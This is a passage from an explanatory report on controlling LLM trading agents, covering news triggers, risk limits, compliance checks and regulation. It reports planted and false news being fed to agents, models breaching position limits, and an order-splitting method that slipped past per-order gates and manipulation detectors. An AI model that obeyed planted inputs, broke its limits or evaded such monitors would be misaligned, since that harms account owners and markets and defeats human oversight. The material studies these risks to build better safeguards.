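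*High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Graph Spanning Ratio* (2025) reports a live-style test on S&P 500 stocks with a 32-day window. The method flagged August 2015, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 7.7% in three days, but a simple price threshold would have caught that too. The more complex method is more likely to be useful for detecting changes in variance, which were more frequent than changes in average return.

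### Turning headlines into events

Code cannot compare a headline with a threshold, so a news trigger first needs a language model to convert the text into a typed event, a record with fixed fields. In the study by Kargarzadeh and colleagues, an LLM labeled a sample of articles with one of 17 event types, such as earnings or legal news, and five yes-or-no attributes, including whether the article was a rumor or came from a primary source. A much smaller model trained on those labels then labeled most of the remaining articles. The whole process cost about $156. The small model chose the same main event type as the LLM for 87.5% of test articles, but this figure does not show how often the LLM was right.

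With typed events, a news trigger can be an ordinary rule:

> If an event names a share the account holds, is classified as "legal or regulatory", comes from a primary source and is the first report of its story, the agent may not buy more of that share until a person has read the source.

Counting only the first report of a story prevents many repeat alarms, because 55% of the articles Kargarzadeh and colleagues studied were follow-ups.

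Scores are riskier to use than categories. The news agent in *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) rates each event's strength and urgency from 0 to 1. The false-alarm rate of a rule that fires at an urgency of 0.8 is unknown until someone compares past scores with later price moves. The direction of the news may be the least useful field. Feng and colleagues found that the news sentiment STEWARD recorded was uncorrelated with later price moves. However, Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that when a company's forecast was neither good nor bad news, its share still moved 1.29 times as much as usual on publication day. News may therefore be a better reason to reduce trade sizes than to buy or sell.

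### Invented, false and planted news

An LLM may report an event that its sources do not contain. *Structured Event Representation and Stock Return Predictability* (2025) tries to prevent this by putting worked examples in the LLM's instructions. STEWARD instead uses code to check the output afterwards, dropping any reported change in the news whose keywords and share symbols appear neither in the source text nor in the system's earlier record. This simple check helps guard against invented events, but it does not catch false stories that are in the feed.

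False news can move whole markets, so a system can't verify a report by waiting for prices to react. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) found that invented but plausible news changed a trading agent's decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for planted orders. They recommend checking claims against independent sources.

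Feng and colleagues tested STEWARD by planting items in its recorded inputs from ten mornings. The news agent left them out of its report in all 20 replays. When the researchers bypassed that agent and put the items directly into the Portfolio Manager's input, the Portfolio Manager followed them in none of 30 replays. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and replays of the same mornings are not fully independent. The planted items also contained orders or extravagant claims, which are easier to reject than a sober false report.

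### Warnings and binding rules

The same signal can reach an agent as a warning or as a binding rule. In STEWARD, a bearish news event is a warning. The Portfolio Manager reads it with its other inputs and may buy anyway, as it sometimes did in its first quarter. The 3% daily loss limit is a binding rule. Once the account reaches it, code rejects every purchase, regardless of the Portfolio Manager's arguments or the Risk Manager's approval. A soft limit falls between the two and requires a person's approval.

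A warning suits a noisy signal because the agent can ignore false alarms, but it relies on the agent's judgment, which may be what has failed. A binding rule works regardless of the agent's judgment, but it also acts on every false alarm. That tradeoff is usually acceptable for prices and account values that code reads from the broker. Binding rules are harder to justify for news, because anyone who can plant a convincing story can trigger them. A rule that sells the holding lets an attacker force a sale at a bad price, while the worst result of a rule that only blocks purchases until a person has checked the source is a missed purchase.

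## How should risk limits be set, and how often will a good agent breach them?

Risk limits restrict how much an account may hold, trade or lose. Limits on holdings and trading can stop a bad order before it reaches the market. Loss limits act only after losses have occurred, and a good agent will sometimes reach them through bad luck alone.

### A set of limits for the example account

The values below for position, sector, total exposure and daily loss are STEWARD's. The other three are illustrative.

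| Limit | Example value | On $10 million | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | 5% of the account per order | $500,000 | A miscalculated order |
| Position | 20% in one share | $2 million | Bad news at one company |
| Sector | 40% in one industry | $4 million | A slump in one industry |
| Total exposure | 90% of the account | $9 million | Running out of cash, or borrowing |
| Trades per day | 20 orders | | A fault that repeats an order |
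| Daily loss | 3% in a day | $300,000 | A sudden fault or shock |
| Drawdown | 10% below the highest value | $1 million at the start | Losses spread over weeks |

Loss limits and leverage limits have to be set together. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five LLMs simulated money and allowed leverage of up to five times, so they could hold positions worth five times the account's own money. The rules also suspended trading for the session after a 5% loss since the previous close. At full leverage, a 1% fall in the market costs 5% of the account, so an ordinary bad day would suspend the agent.

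FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a futures industry association, recommends that systems refuse orders in any product that lacks a size limit and check an order again whenever the trader modifies it. Where possible, staff who are independent of trading should manage position limits. For repeated trades, it recommends disabling a strategy after a set number of fills without human intervention, until an authorized person re-enables it. The trading firm chooses the number because the right value depends on the strategy. STEWARD placed about five orders a day, so a limit of 20 would leave it plenty of room.

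### Checks before and after an order

A check before an order can reject it, but only based on facts known at that moment, such as the order's size, its price and the position it would create. A check after the order can measure losses and compare the agent's records with the broker's, but by then the account owns the shares. FIA treats checks before the order as the main protection against errors, with later checks as a complement. STEWARD's daily loss rule combines the two by measuring past losses and then blocking new purchases.

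The position check should count orders that are still waiting to be filled:

position after the order = (value held + waiting purchases + new order) ÷ account value

Suppose the example account holds $1.2 million of a share and has $500,000 of pending buy orders for it, and the agent tries to buy another $500,000. The position could reach 22%, so the code should reject the order. A check that ignored the pending orders would calculate 17% and accept the new order.

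Each of these checks can be a hard limit, which blocks the order, or a soft limit, which raises a warning or requires approval. FIA suggests using both for positions, with a warning near the limit and a rejection at it. In STEWARD, the Risk Manager agent reviews only the plans that pass the hard limits. Over the deployment, it rejected 4 of 90 plans and made 146 smaller edits. If the Risk Manager's call fails, the system rejects the plan.

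An LLM can breach a limit written into its instructions. Zhao and colleagues told five models the rules and used a separate program to score their compliance over 30 days in April and May 2026. The models passed the hard rules between 61% (Qwen3-Max) and 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. The limit on holding too much of one asset was a recurring problem, often because the model wrongly combined its existing holding, the new order and recent price moves. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but ordinary code does this calculation correctly every time. Profits did not indicate compliance either. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both gained about 5.7% in the rule-following test, but they passed the hard rules 88% and 68% of the time, respectively.

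### How permitted trades add up

A limit on each order does not limit the size of a position. Four orders of $500,000 build a 20% position, and only the position check would stop a fifth. Similarly, the position and sector checks do not limit the total held in related stocks across different sectors. Suppose the agent puts 20% of the account each into Nvidia, Broadcom, Alphabet and Meta, and 10% into Amazon, in orders of no more than 5%. No position exceeds 20%, and total exposure is exactly 90%. No sector exceeds 40%, because standard classifications put Nvidia and Broadcom in technology, Alphabet and Meta in communication services, and Amazon among consumer companies.

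Yet all five depend on spending on AI and data centers. If each has a yearly volatility of 35% and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the account's volatility is 26% instead of the 10% its owner intended, and its typical daily swing is $164,000 instead of $63,000. None of the checks detects this because each measures size, not how closely the holdings move together. One remedy is to estimate the whole account's volatility before each order and reject orders that would raise it above a set level. That estimate depends on correlations, which are slow to measure, so it should supplement the size limits.

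A holding can also grow as a share of the account without any order. If an 18% holding rises by 40% while everything else stays flat, it becomes about 23.5% of the account. Such price moves may explain why STEWARD's exposure could slightly exceed its cap. Its code rejected purchases that would take net exposure past 90%, and Feng and colleagues report that gross exposure never exceeded 92%. A daily check of existing holdings would catch this drift, but someone must decide whether a breach should trigger a sale or only block further purchases.

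Copies of the same agent can also exceed a limit together while each stays within it. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents belonging to their company, Hygentra, which sells agent trading. Each agent could hold at most five positions at once. From May 2026 the company ran a second copy of each agent alongside the first, and 31% of the second copies' positions matched the asset and direction of one the first copy already held. The study checked each copy against the limit separately, so an agent's two copies could hold ten positions between them without a recorded breach.

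### How often a loss limit stops a good agent

Suppose a rule stops the agent if the account ever falls by a fraction L below its starting value during T years. The standard model for this is Brownian motion, in which the account drifts upward at a rate μ a year, with volatility σ, and each moment's random move is independent of the last. The chance of reaching the limit is

P = Φ((−L − μT) ÷ σ√T) + e^(−2μL/σ²) × Φ((−L + μT) ÷ σ√T)

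where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term covers accounts that end the period below the limit, and the second covers accounts that touch it and recover.

For the skilled agent, μ and σ are both 10%. With a 10% limit over one year, the terms are Φ(−2) = 2.3% and e^(−2) × Φ(0) = 6.8%, for a total breach probability of about 9%. Three quarters of the skilled agents that this limit stops would have finished the year above it if they had kept trading. For the unskilled agent, μ is zero and both terms are 15.9%, for a total of 32%. The table gives the probabilities for other limits and for drawdown limits of the same size, measured from the peak.

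| Limit | Skilled, from the start | Unskilled, from the start | Skilled, from the peak | Unskilled, from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 62% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 9% | 32% | 33% | 63% |
| 15% | 2% | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 5% | 1% | 9% |

*Chance of reaching the limit within one year, ignoring interest on cash.*

No row in the table separates skilled from unskilled agents well. A 10% limit from the start is three and a half times as likely to stop an unskilled agent as a skilled one, but it still misses two thirds of the unskilled agents. A 5% limit stops most of the unskilled agents but also a third of the skilled ones.

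How often a skilled agent breaches a loss limit depends on the size of the limit relative to the account's volatility. An owner who wants a 5% limit instead of a 10% one could run the same strategy with half as much money invested, which would lower both volatility and expected return to 5%. The agent would then have the same 9% chance of reaching the 5% limit as it had of reaching the 10% limit before. It is better to choose the tolerable loss first and fit the volatility to it than to set a tight limit on a volatile account and often stop good agents.

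### Why drawdown limits fire more often

A limit measured from the peak is stricter because every new high raises the level at which it fires. In the table, a 10% limit from the peak stops almost the same share of each agent in a year as a 5% limit from the start. The average wait before a drawdown of size L is

average wait = (σ² ÷ 2μ²) × (e^(2μL/σ²) − 1 − 2μL/σ²)

or L² ÷ σ² if the agent has no skill. For the 10% rule, this gives 2.2 years for the skilled agent and one year for the unskilled one. *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (2014) uses renewal theory, the mathematics of events that start a new cycle each time they happen, to study how often drawdowns recur. If a person re-arms the rule each time and measures the next drawdown from the account's value that day, the skilled agent fires it four or five times a decade and the unskilled agent about ten times.

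Adding a warning at 5% would barely help a person tell which agent is running the account, because the skilled agent would reach it every four months or so and the unskilled agent every three.

An agent is also more likely to breach a drawdown limit the longer it runs. A 15% limit stops about 7% of skilled agents in the first year, but about 72% over ten years. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) derives how the worst drawdown depends on average return and the Sharpe ratio, so that funds with records of different lengths can be compared. An owner who runs an agent for years should expect drawdowns that would look alarming in its first few months. By contrast, only 13.5% of skilled agents would ever hit a limit set 10% below the starting value, however long they ran, because their gains carry the account away from it. As the account grows, that limit also protects a smaller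 share of it.

### The triple penance rule

A related question is how long to wait for an agent to recover. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, show that under standard assumptions recovery takes three times as long as the fall. If returns are independent and normal, the loss that only a fraction of agents exceed at time t is zσ√t − μt, where z is 1.645 for the unluckiest 5%. Early on, the random term grows faster than the drift, and later the drift catches up. The loss is largest at

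t* = (zσ ÷ 2μ)² years, when it equals (zσ)² ÷ 4μ

and it returns to zero at 4t*. The fall therefore takes t* and the recovery 3t*.

The skilled agent's worst loss is 6.8%, after about eight months, and it breaks even after 2.7 years. Someone who allows a year for recovery from such a loss would dismiss a skilled agent long before it could be expected to break even.

A loss limit set at this 6.8% would eventually stop 26% of skilled agents, not 5%. The 5% is the share below the line on one particular date, while a limit stops every agent that touches it on any date. The chance of ever touching it is e^(−z²/2), which gives the 26% whatever the agent's Sharpe ratio.

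The formula also assumes that each month's return is independent of the last. Bailey and López de Prado find that ignoring dependence between months can understate the potential losses of hedge fund strategies by as much as 70%, and estimate that some funds may be firing more than three times as many skilled managers as they intend. For the example account, suppose a fifth of any unexpected gain or loss in one month carries over into the next. A yearly volatility that looks like 10% when scaled up from monthly figures is then about 12%, and the share of skilled agents that breach a 10% limit on losses from the starting balance roughly doubles, to about 17%. An agent that adds to existing trades or holds assets that seldom trade could easily produce such returns.

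### When stopping helps

Everything so far concerns how often a limit stops an agent. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on what the agent would have earned afterwards. Kaminski and Lo (2014), in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?*, define the stopping premium as the change in expected return that a stop-loss rule causes:

stopping premium = share of time stopped × (cash return − expected return while stopped)

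If returns are a random walk, a past loss doesn't predict future returns, so the strategy's expected return is the same during a stop as at any other time. The premium is then always negative for a strategy that beats cash on average. If the rule keeps the skilled agent in cash for a tenth of the time, it costs 1% a year, or $100,000. The premium can be positive if losses tend to continue, as they do when returns have momentum.

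Market evidence on stop-loss rules is mixed. Kaminski and Lo used daily futures prices from 1993 to 2011 to test a rule that moved money from shares to bonds after losses. One setting raised the return by 1.5%, cut volatility by 5% and improved the Sharpe ratio by as much as 20%. The rule benefited from bonds' tendency to do well after long stock market losses in those years, which may not happen again. Research Affiliates, an investment firm, uses stop-losses on single positions and on whole strategies. Varma reports in *The Stop-Loss That Stops Gains* that mechanical drawdown rules rarely helped across dozens of exchange-traded funds over nearly three decades.

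STEWARD's stop orders show the same ambiguity. The shares they sold beat the market by an average of 4.1 percentage points over the next 20 trading days, which suggests that the stops often sold too early. But those holdings would have gained only about $700 more by the end of the study, compared with $19,900 for the holdings the agents chose to sell. The results differ because the first measure treats every sale equally, while the second depends on the size of each holding and runs to the end of the study.

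Unlike a loss on a stock index, a loss by an agent is also evidence about its skill. Suppose the owner thinks the skilled and unskilled agents are equally likely. Of the agents that a 10% limit stops within a year, 22% are skilled, so the average stopped agent still has an expected return of 2.2% above cash. Stopping gives up that return, although few owners would accept 10% volatility to earn it. If the unskilled agent instead loses 3% a year against cash, perhaps through trading costs, the average stopped agent loses about 0.7%, and stopping raises the expected return. The case for a limit is therefore strongest against agents that lose money steadily, for example through a fault or an outdated strategy. What to do with the holdings after a breach is a separate decision.

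### Why a 3% daily limit should almost never fire

STEWARD's account had a yearly volatility of 9.0%, or 0.57% a day, so a 3% daily loss is 5.3 standard deviations. If returns were normally distributed, the account would lose that much in a day about once in 65,000 years. With the fat-tailed distribution used earlier to set shock thresholds, it would happen about once every three years. At that rate, the chance of at least one such loss in 102 trading days is roughly one in seven, so it is unsurprising that the breaker never tripped.

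The 3% limit is still useful because a daily loss that large in an account this calm probably means something is wrong, such as a position far larger than intended or a price that has jumped. A 2% limit would fire about once a year under the same fat-tailed assumption. But in the concentrated account of five AI-related shares, which has 26% volatility, a 3% daily loss is only 1.8 standard deviations and would happen about once every 30 trading days, even with normal returns.

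### What the limits did in STEWARD's backtest

Because the live run barely tested the rules, Feng and colleagues also simulated them without an LLM on prices from 2015 to 2026. Each week the simulation bought ten of the system's 80 shares, either at random or by strongest recent gains (momentum). It then applied some or all of the rules and charged 0.05% for each purchase or sale. They ran the random version 50 times.

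| How the simulation chose shares | Rules applied | Yearly growth | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (median of 50) | None | 17% | 37% | 0.81 |
| Random (median of 50) | All | 14% | 28% | 0.82 |
| Momentum | None | 61% | 61% | 1.15 |
| Momentum | Stop orders only | 58% | 61% | 1.12 |
| Momentum | All except the 3% breaker | 50% | 60% | 1.09 |
| Momentum | All except stop orders | 40% | 36% | 1.26 |
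| Momentum | All | 41% | 33% | 1.30 |

The rules lowered the maximum drawdown in all 50 random versions, but these were not 50 independent tests, since all of them chose from the same shares over the same years. The Sharpe ratio hardly changed, and moving about a quarter of the shares into cash would have produced roughly the same growth and drawdown without any rules. With momentum, the rules did better than holding more cash would have, and the Sharpe ratio rose from 1.15 to 1.30.

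Stop orders contributed little to the smaller drawdowns, while removing the breaker raised the momentum version's maximum drawdown from 33% to 60%. In the simulation, the breaker sold everything at the close of any day with a loss of 3% or more and bought back at the next opening, so its direct effect was to avoid holding positions overnight after very bad days. The live rule is meant to do more, since it can sell during the day.

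The growth figures are not very informative on their own because the simulation used the system's 2026 list of shares, which favors companies that had done well by then. Feng and colleagues say only comparisons between versions are meaningful. The rules did not prevent large losses. When chip shares fell in summer 2026, the momentum version lost 27% with all the rules in place, compared with 46% without them. The live account lost only 0.3% in that period because the agents had already sold their chip shares in May.

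Limits may also have reduced the live account's return. A simulation that followed the Portfolio Manager's targets, with the Risk Manager's edits and the system's exits, returned 12.2%, while the live account returned 5.0%. The live account was 56% invested on average, compared with 79% in the simulation. This was partly because the hard rules trimmed purchases, but 180 of the 492 orders also went unfilled, and the data do not separate the two effects.

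### Can an agent keep its limits and still lose money?

In Hygentra's study of its own product, Naja and colleagues analyzed 2,627 trades made between February and August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. Of these, 82% were simulated at live prices and the rest were real orders. Each trade had a stop set at the beginning, and 97.5% of the total loss fell within those stops. The agents did not widen their stops or trade more often after losses, which human traders often do.

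That percentage is a generous measure because a small overshoot adds little to the total. Depending on the agent, between 1.7% and 12.5% of losing trades closed more than 0.05 percentage points beyond the stop. The trades were also simulated, so they provide little evidence of how well stops would work in a fast market, when real orders may fill at much worse prices. Position size was missing for about 89% of trades, so we cannot tell from the study what these results meant for an account's drawdown. The record also includes 13 days in August when the company's system was not executing stops.

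In one clear breach, which lasted 28 days, an agent held up to seven positions despite its limit of five. It went on to have the best results of the four agents, with an average gain of 0.84% per trade, so you couldn't tell from its profits that the limit had failed.

The agent with the most trades kept its losses almost entirely within its stops and still lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Its average win was 1.14% and its average loss 0.92%, so it needed to win 0.92 ÷ (1.14 + 0.92), or about 45%, of its trades to break even, but it won 42.5%. Recalculating its results as if every stop had worked perfectly still gives an average loss of 0.023% per trade.

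## Which broken rules should stop an agent, and what does the law require?

Risk limits protect the account's owner from losses, while compliance rules mostly protect other people, such as a client whose mandate forbids tobacco shares or a trader misled by a false order. An agent can break compliance rules while making money, so a loss limit won't detect the violation. A separate trigger can prevent a violation only if a single order is enough to reveal it.

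### Rules a computer can check on one order

The simplest compliance trigger checks each order against a list of restricted securities and rejects any match. A similar check can confirm that the account has permission to trade a product such as options.

To catch a self-match, the code must also know the account's open orders. Suppose an agent has an open order to sell 100 shares at $50.10 and then sends an order to buy 100 at the same price. If the exchange matches the two, the agent has traded with itself. The shares don't change owners, but other traders see a sale and may overestimate interest in the stock. Doing this deliberately is a form of manipulation called wash trading. An agent that quotes both buy and sell prices can do it by accident, and code can prevent this by rejecting any order that would match one of the account's open orders.

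These checks work well as hard limits because each has a yes-or-no answer and a mistaken block does little harm. The difficult judgments come when someone writes the list. For example, a ban on tobacco companies doesn't specify whether it covers supermarkets that sell cigarettes or funds that hold tobacco shares. A person should decide such cases once, so that an LLM doesn't decide them again for every order.

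One rejected order should not stop an agent, because the check has already prevented the harm. But an agent that learns why its order failed can try again with a smaller order or a similar product. A second trigger should therefore count rejections and pause the agent after, say, five in a day.

### Conduct visible only in a pattern

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. For example, a trader who wants to sell 200 shares might first place orders to buy 6,000 just below the current price. Other traders see strong demand and raise their bids. The trader sells the 200 shares at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. Layering is a version that spreads the misleading orders over several prices.

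Each of these orders could pass every check above. A lawful market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, can leave a similar record because it cancels and replaces its remaining quotes when one of them fills. The difference is intent, which code can't detect by reading orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a study of compliance controls for trading agents, notes that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) treats the intent to cancel before execution as material.

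Timing is another obstacle, because a spoofing pattern ends with a cancellation, and refusing it would leave the misleading orders in the market. Code can only block the agent's later orders, so a person usually has time to look at the evidence first.

### Two Claude models in a simulated market

Nandi and colleagues, independent researchers, built a simulated exchange and published their results in November 2026. Two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, traded on it in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. In half the sessions it had to buy 40 lots (trading units) cheaply. In the other half it acted as a market maker with a position of at most 30 lots. The instructions in half the sessions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

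Some sessions had an order gate, code that checks each order before it reaches the market. The per-order gate rejected orders that would trade against the account's own, orders larger than twice the quantity others usually had waiting at the best price, and orders that would place the account at a third price on the same side. The aggregate gate also capped the account's total open orders on each side at twice that usual quantity.

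Detectors then searched the records for self-matches and for three patterns that resemble spoofing: a very large order, orders at three or more prices, and a group of orders with a large total. A pattern counted only if the account traded on the opposite side while the orders were open, then canceled them mostly unfilled within three minutes of placing them.

Neither model set off a spoofing detector. Every alert was for a self-match, and all came from market making. The table compares the sessions with no gate to those with the aggregate gate. Two-sided fills are the smaller of lots bought and lots sold, averaged over sessions.

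| Model | Reminder | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Two-sided fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | No | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | No | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
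| Haiku 5.5 | Yes | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The aggregate gate cut Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15% on average. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 came from the rule against quoting at a third price, 16 from the self-match check and 9 from the cap on total orders. The third-price rule is a precaution against layering, which the detectors never found in Sonnet's sessions. A gate with only the self-match check would have removed every alert, but the study didn't measure how many fills it would have prevented.

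The reminder lowered Sonnet's alert rate without a detectable change in its fills. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without it, so the reminder had little to improve, and it reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots per session. The self-match check works the same way whichever model sends the order, but anyone who relies on written instructions would have to repeat this test for each new model.

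### Why zero alerts can mislead

A gate can make an alert impossible. The simulated market has about 10 lots waiting at the best price, so the aggregate gate caps the account's open orders on each side at about 20 lots. The detector for groups of orders raises an alert only at 30 lots or more, so even an agent trying to manipulate the price can't trigger it. The self-match check likewise prevents the self-match detector from raising alerts. A supervisor who wants to know how the agent behaves should therefore read the log of rejected orders, which includes Sonnet's 16 attempted self-matches.

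A gate that checks each order separately is also easy to get around. It rejects one order of 60 lots but accepts six orders of 10 lots at the same price. Nandi and colleagues ran a script that split orders this way in 40 sessions. The detectors for single large orders and for orders at several prices caught none of the sessions, while the detector that adds orders together caught all 40.

A search program then looked for order schedules that would benefit from moving the price without causing an alert. The schedules it found caused no alerts in 2,400 test sessions. The best-documented one kept 81% of the benefit that the six-order script gained with no gate in place. It used two orders of 40 lots, one after the other, and traded only while the open order was just too far from the best price for the detectors to count it. On real price data with no gate, however, the schedules set off alerts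 in 16 to 23 of 30 periods. They also lost money overall, because the price benefit didn't cover their trading costs.

A statistical detector trained on similar schedules caught all 2,400 sessions. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, lawful market maker, but none of 400 sessions by four other lawful trading programs. If one in 1,000 of that market maker's sessions were manipulative, the detector would flag about 150 lawful sessions for each manipulative one. If every alert stopped trading, a lawful market maker like this one would have to stop about once every 80 minutes.

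Alerting a person is therefore the better response to a suspicious pattern. The agent can have less independence until the review is finished. With demotion, for example, a person would have to approve its orders in that share.

The researchers also asked Sonnet to design schedules that would evade the detectors. It refused in all 240 rounds, which is reassuring, but they tested only one model and one wording of the request. A person could also find such schedules with a search program, without Sonnet's help.

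Nandi and colleagues list several limits. The simulated market has one account and one security, and its price response comes from an assumed rule or from data on five stocks on one day in 2012. The study covers two models from one company and one wording of each instruction. The analysis excluded the 7% to 8% of sessions that contained a reply the program could not read. The same researchers wrote the strategies, labels and detectors. They conclude that the experiments do not establish legal compliance or how accurate the detectors would be in a real market. The spoofing results are the least certain because neither model attempted spoofing.

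### What EU and UK law requires

The most detailed binding rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

| Article | What sets it off | Required response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | An order outside set limits on price, value or volume, or too many messages to the exchange | Block or cancel | Before the order reaches the market |
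| 15 | A trader without permission for the product, or an order that threatens the firm's own risk limits | Block or cancel | Automatic |
| 15 | A strategy that has run a set number of times | Disable the system until a designated staff member re-enables it | Automatic |
| 16 | Unexpected activity by an algorithm, or an algorithm that trips an exchange's circuit breaker | Alert staff, who must act as soon as possible | Alert within five seconds |
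| 17 | A control on completed trades or exposure | Appropriate action, such as adjusting or shutting down the algorithm | Continuous |
| 13 | Signs of market manipulation | Alert staff, who report to the compliance department | By the start of the next trading day, or its end if the process is manual |
| 9 | The calendar | Self-assessment and validation report | Yearly |

The regulation requires automatic blocks for faults visible in an order and human assessment of signs of manipulation, which matches the division in the technical evidence. The compliance department may then report suspected manipulation to the exchange or the regulator. Firms must also review their surveillance systems at least once a year, including how well the systems avoid false alarms and missed cases.

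Article 12 requires a kill function, defined as the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. It sets no trigger for using the function, which Article 14 leaves to a policy that the firm must write. Cancelling open orders doesn't stop an agent from sending new ones. Article 14 covers that separately by requiring arrangements to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

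Several of these rules specify the override and re-arming steps that AgentSpec's format lacks. A strategy that has reached its execution limit stays disabled until a designated staff member re-enables it. A firm may send an order that a control has blocked only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, which the risk department must verify and a designated person must authorise.

The five-second requirement would rule out relying only on a half-hourly check like STEWARD's. STEWARD traded a paper account, so the regulation did not apply to it. If it had applied, STEWARD's Risk Manager agent probably would not have met Article 16's requirement for independent monitoring either, because the article assigns that work to staff with the authority to challenge the trader.

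### How regulators apply the rules to AI

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), is not binding, but it is the clearest guide to how EU supervisors are likely to treat an AI agent. Under the briefing, trading counts as algorithmic if a program determines any part of an order, such as its timing, price or size, even when a person approves the order. Human approval therefore doesn't exempt a firm's agent from RTS 6. RTS 6 doesn't cover a program that only suggests an investment, as long as the order itself isn't algorithmic.

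ESMA also warns that small changes can accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose an agent's nightly review raises its usual position size by 2% each night. No single change looks important, but after 60 trading days the positions are more than three times as large. To catch this, the review should compare the agent with the last tested version, not with yesterday's version.

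ESMA's examples of events that may call for new tests include changes to decision rules or kill switch logic, retraining and a new outside provider. This suggests that a firm should test a backup LLM before relying on it. Otherwise, a fallback like STEWARD's could switch to an untested model during a trading day.

ESMA says traders should not be able to get around a hard limit by splitting an order into smaller ones. Firms should apply size limits to the original order, to each piece and to the running total. Without the check on the running total, the six-order script gets through. ESMA also strongly recommends adding soft limits and alerting monitoring staff if the warnings repeat. Firms should count how often each control fires. A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

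In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money follow RTS 6. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks, and many ran them on an internal server that no order could bypass. The weaknesses mostly involved people. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked. At some firms, a few people had to handle a large volume of manipulation alerts. Some self-assessments skipped parts of the regulation.

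The FCA did not say how many of the ten firms had each weakness, and its review created no new requirements. But the review suggests that staff time limits the use of pattern alerts. An owner who adds a sensitive spoofing detector also needs someone to read its output. Some firms rechecked a random sample of closed alerts, an easy way to find out whether staff were dismissing real problems.

### US rules for brokers and banks

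The closest US equivalent to RTS 6's order checks is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear erroneous, or involve securities the customer is not allowed to trade. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, and the broker must review its controls every year. Nandi and colleagues note that the rule does not require the caps on total open orders or the limits on cancellations that they tested. They also cite a 2024 notice in which FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains that existing obligations apply to generative AI.

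Banks have separate guidance on the models they use. In its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to review each model at least annually. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Under SR 26-2, the timing and frequency of validation depend on the model's purpose, its method and how often it changes, and the sections on validation and monitoring set no yearly minimum.

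A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose controls for them through their own risk management. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, such as a rule that blocks purchases after a 3% loss, but it probably counts a statistical detector that monitors the agent for manipulation as a model. A bank that follows the guidance exactly could therefore validate the detector but not the LLM agent it monitors.

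SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC, the national bank regulator that jointly issued the guidance, announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, the consultancy CRA still described the request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

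### International advice on human approval

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, has come closest to recommending triggers explicitly for agents. On 10 June 2026, it published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft recommended human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

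The final version followed on 15 October. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, institutions should define specific conditions that require an agent to ask a person for approval. The amount of oversight should depend on the task's importance and risk and on the agent's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB leaves each institution to set its own thresholds. For the $10 million example account, an institution might let the agent place orders of up to $200,000 alone, require approval for orders between $200,000 and $500,000, and block larger ones.

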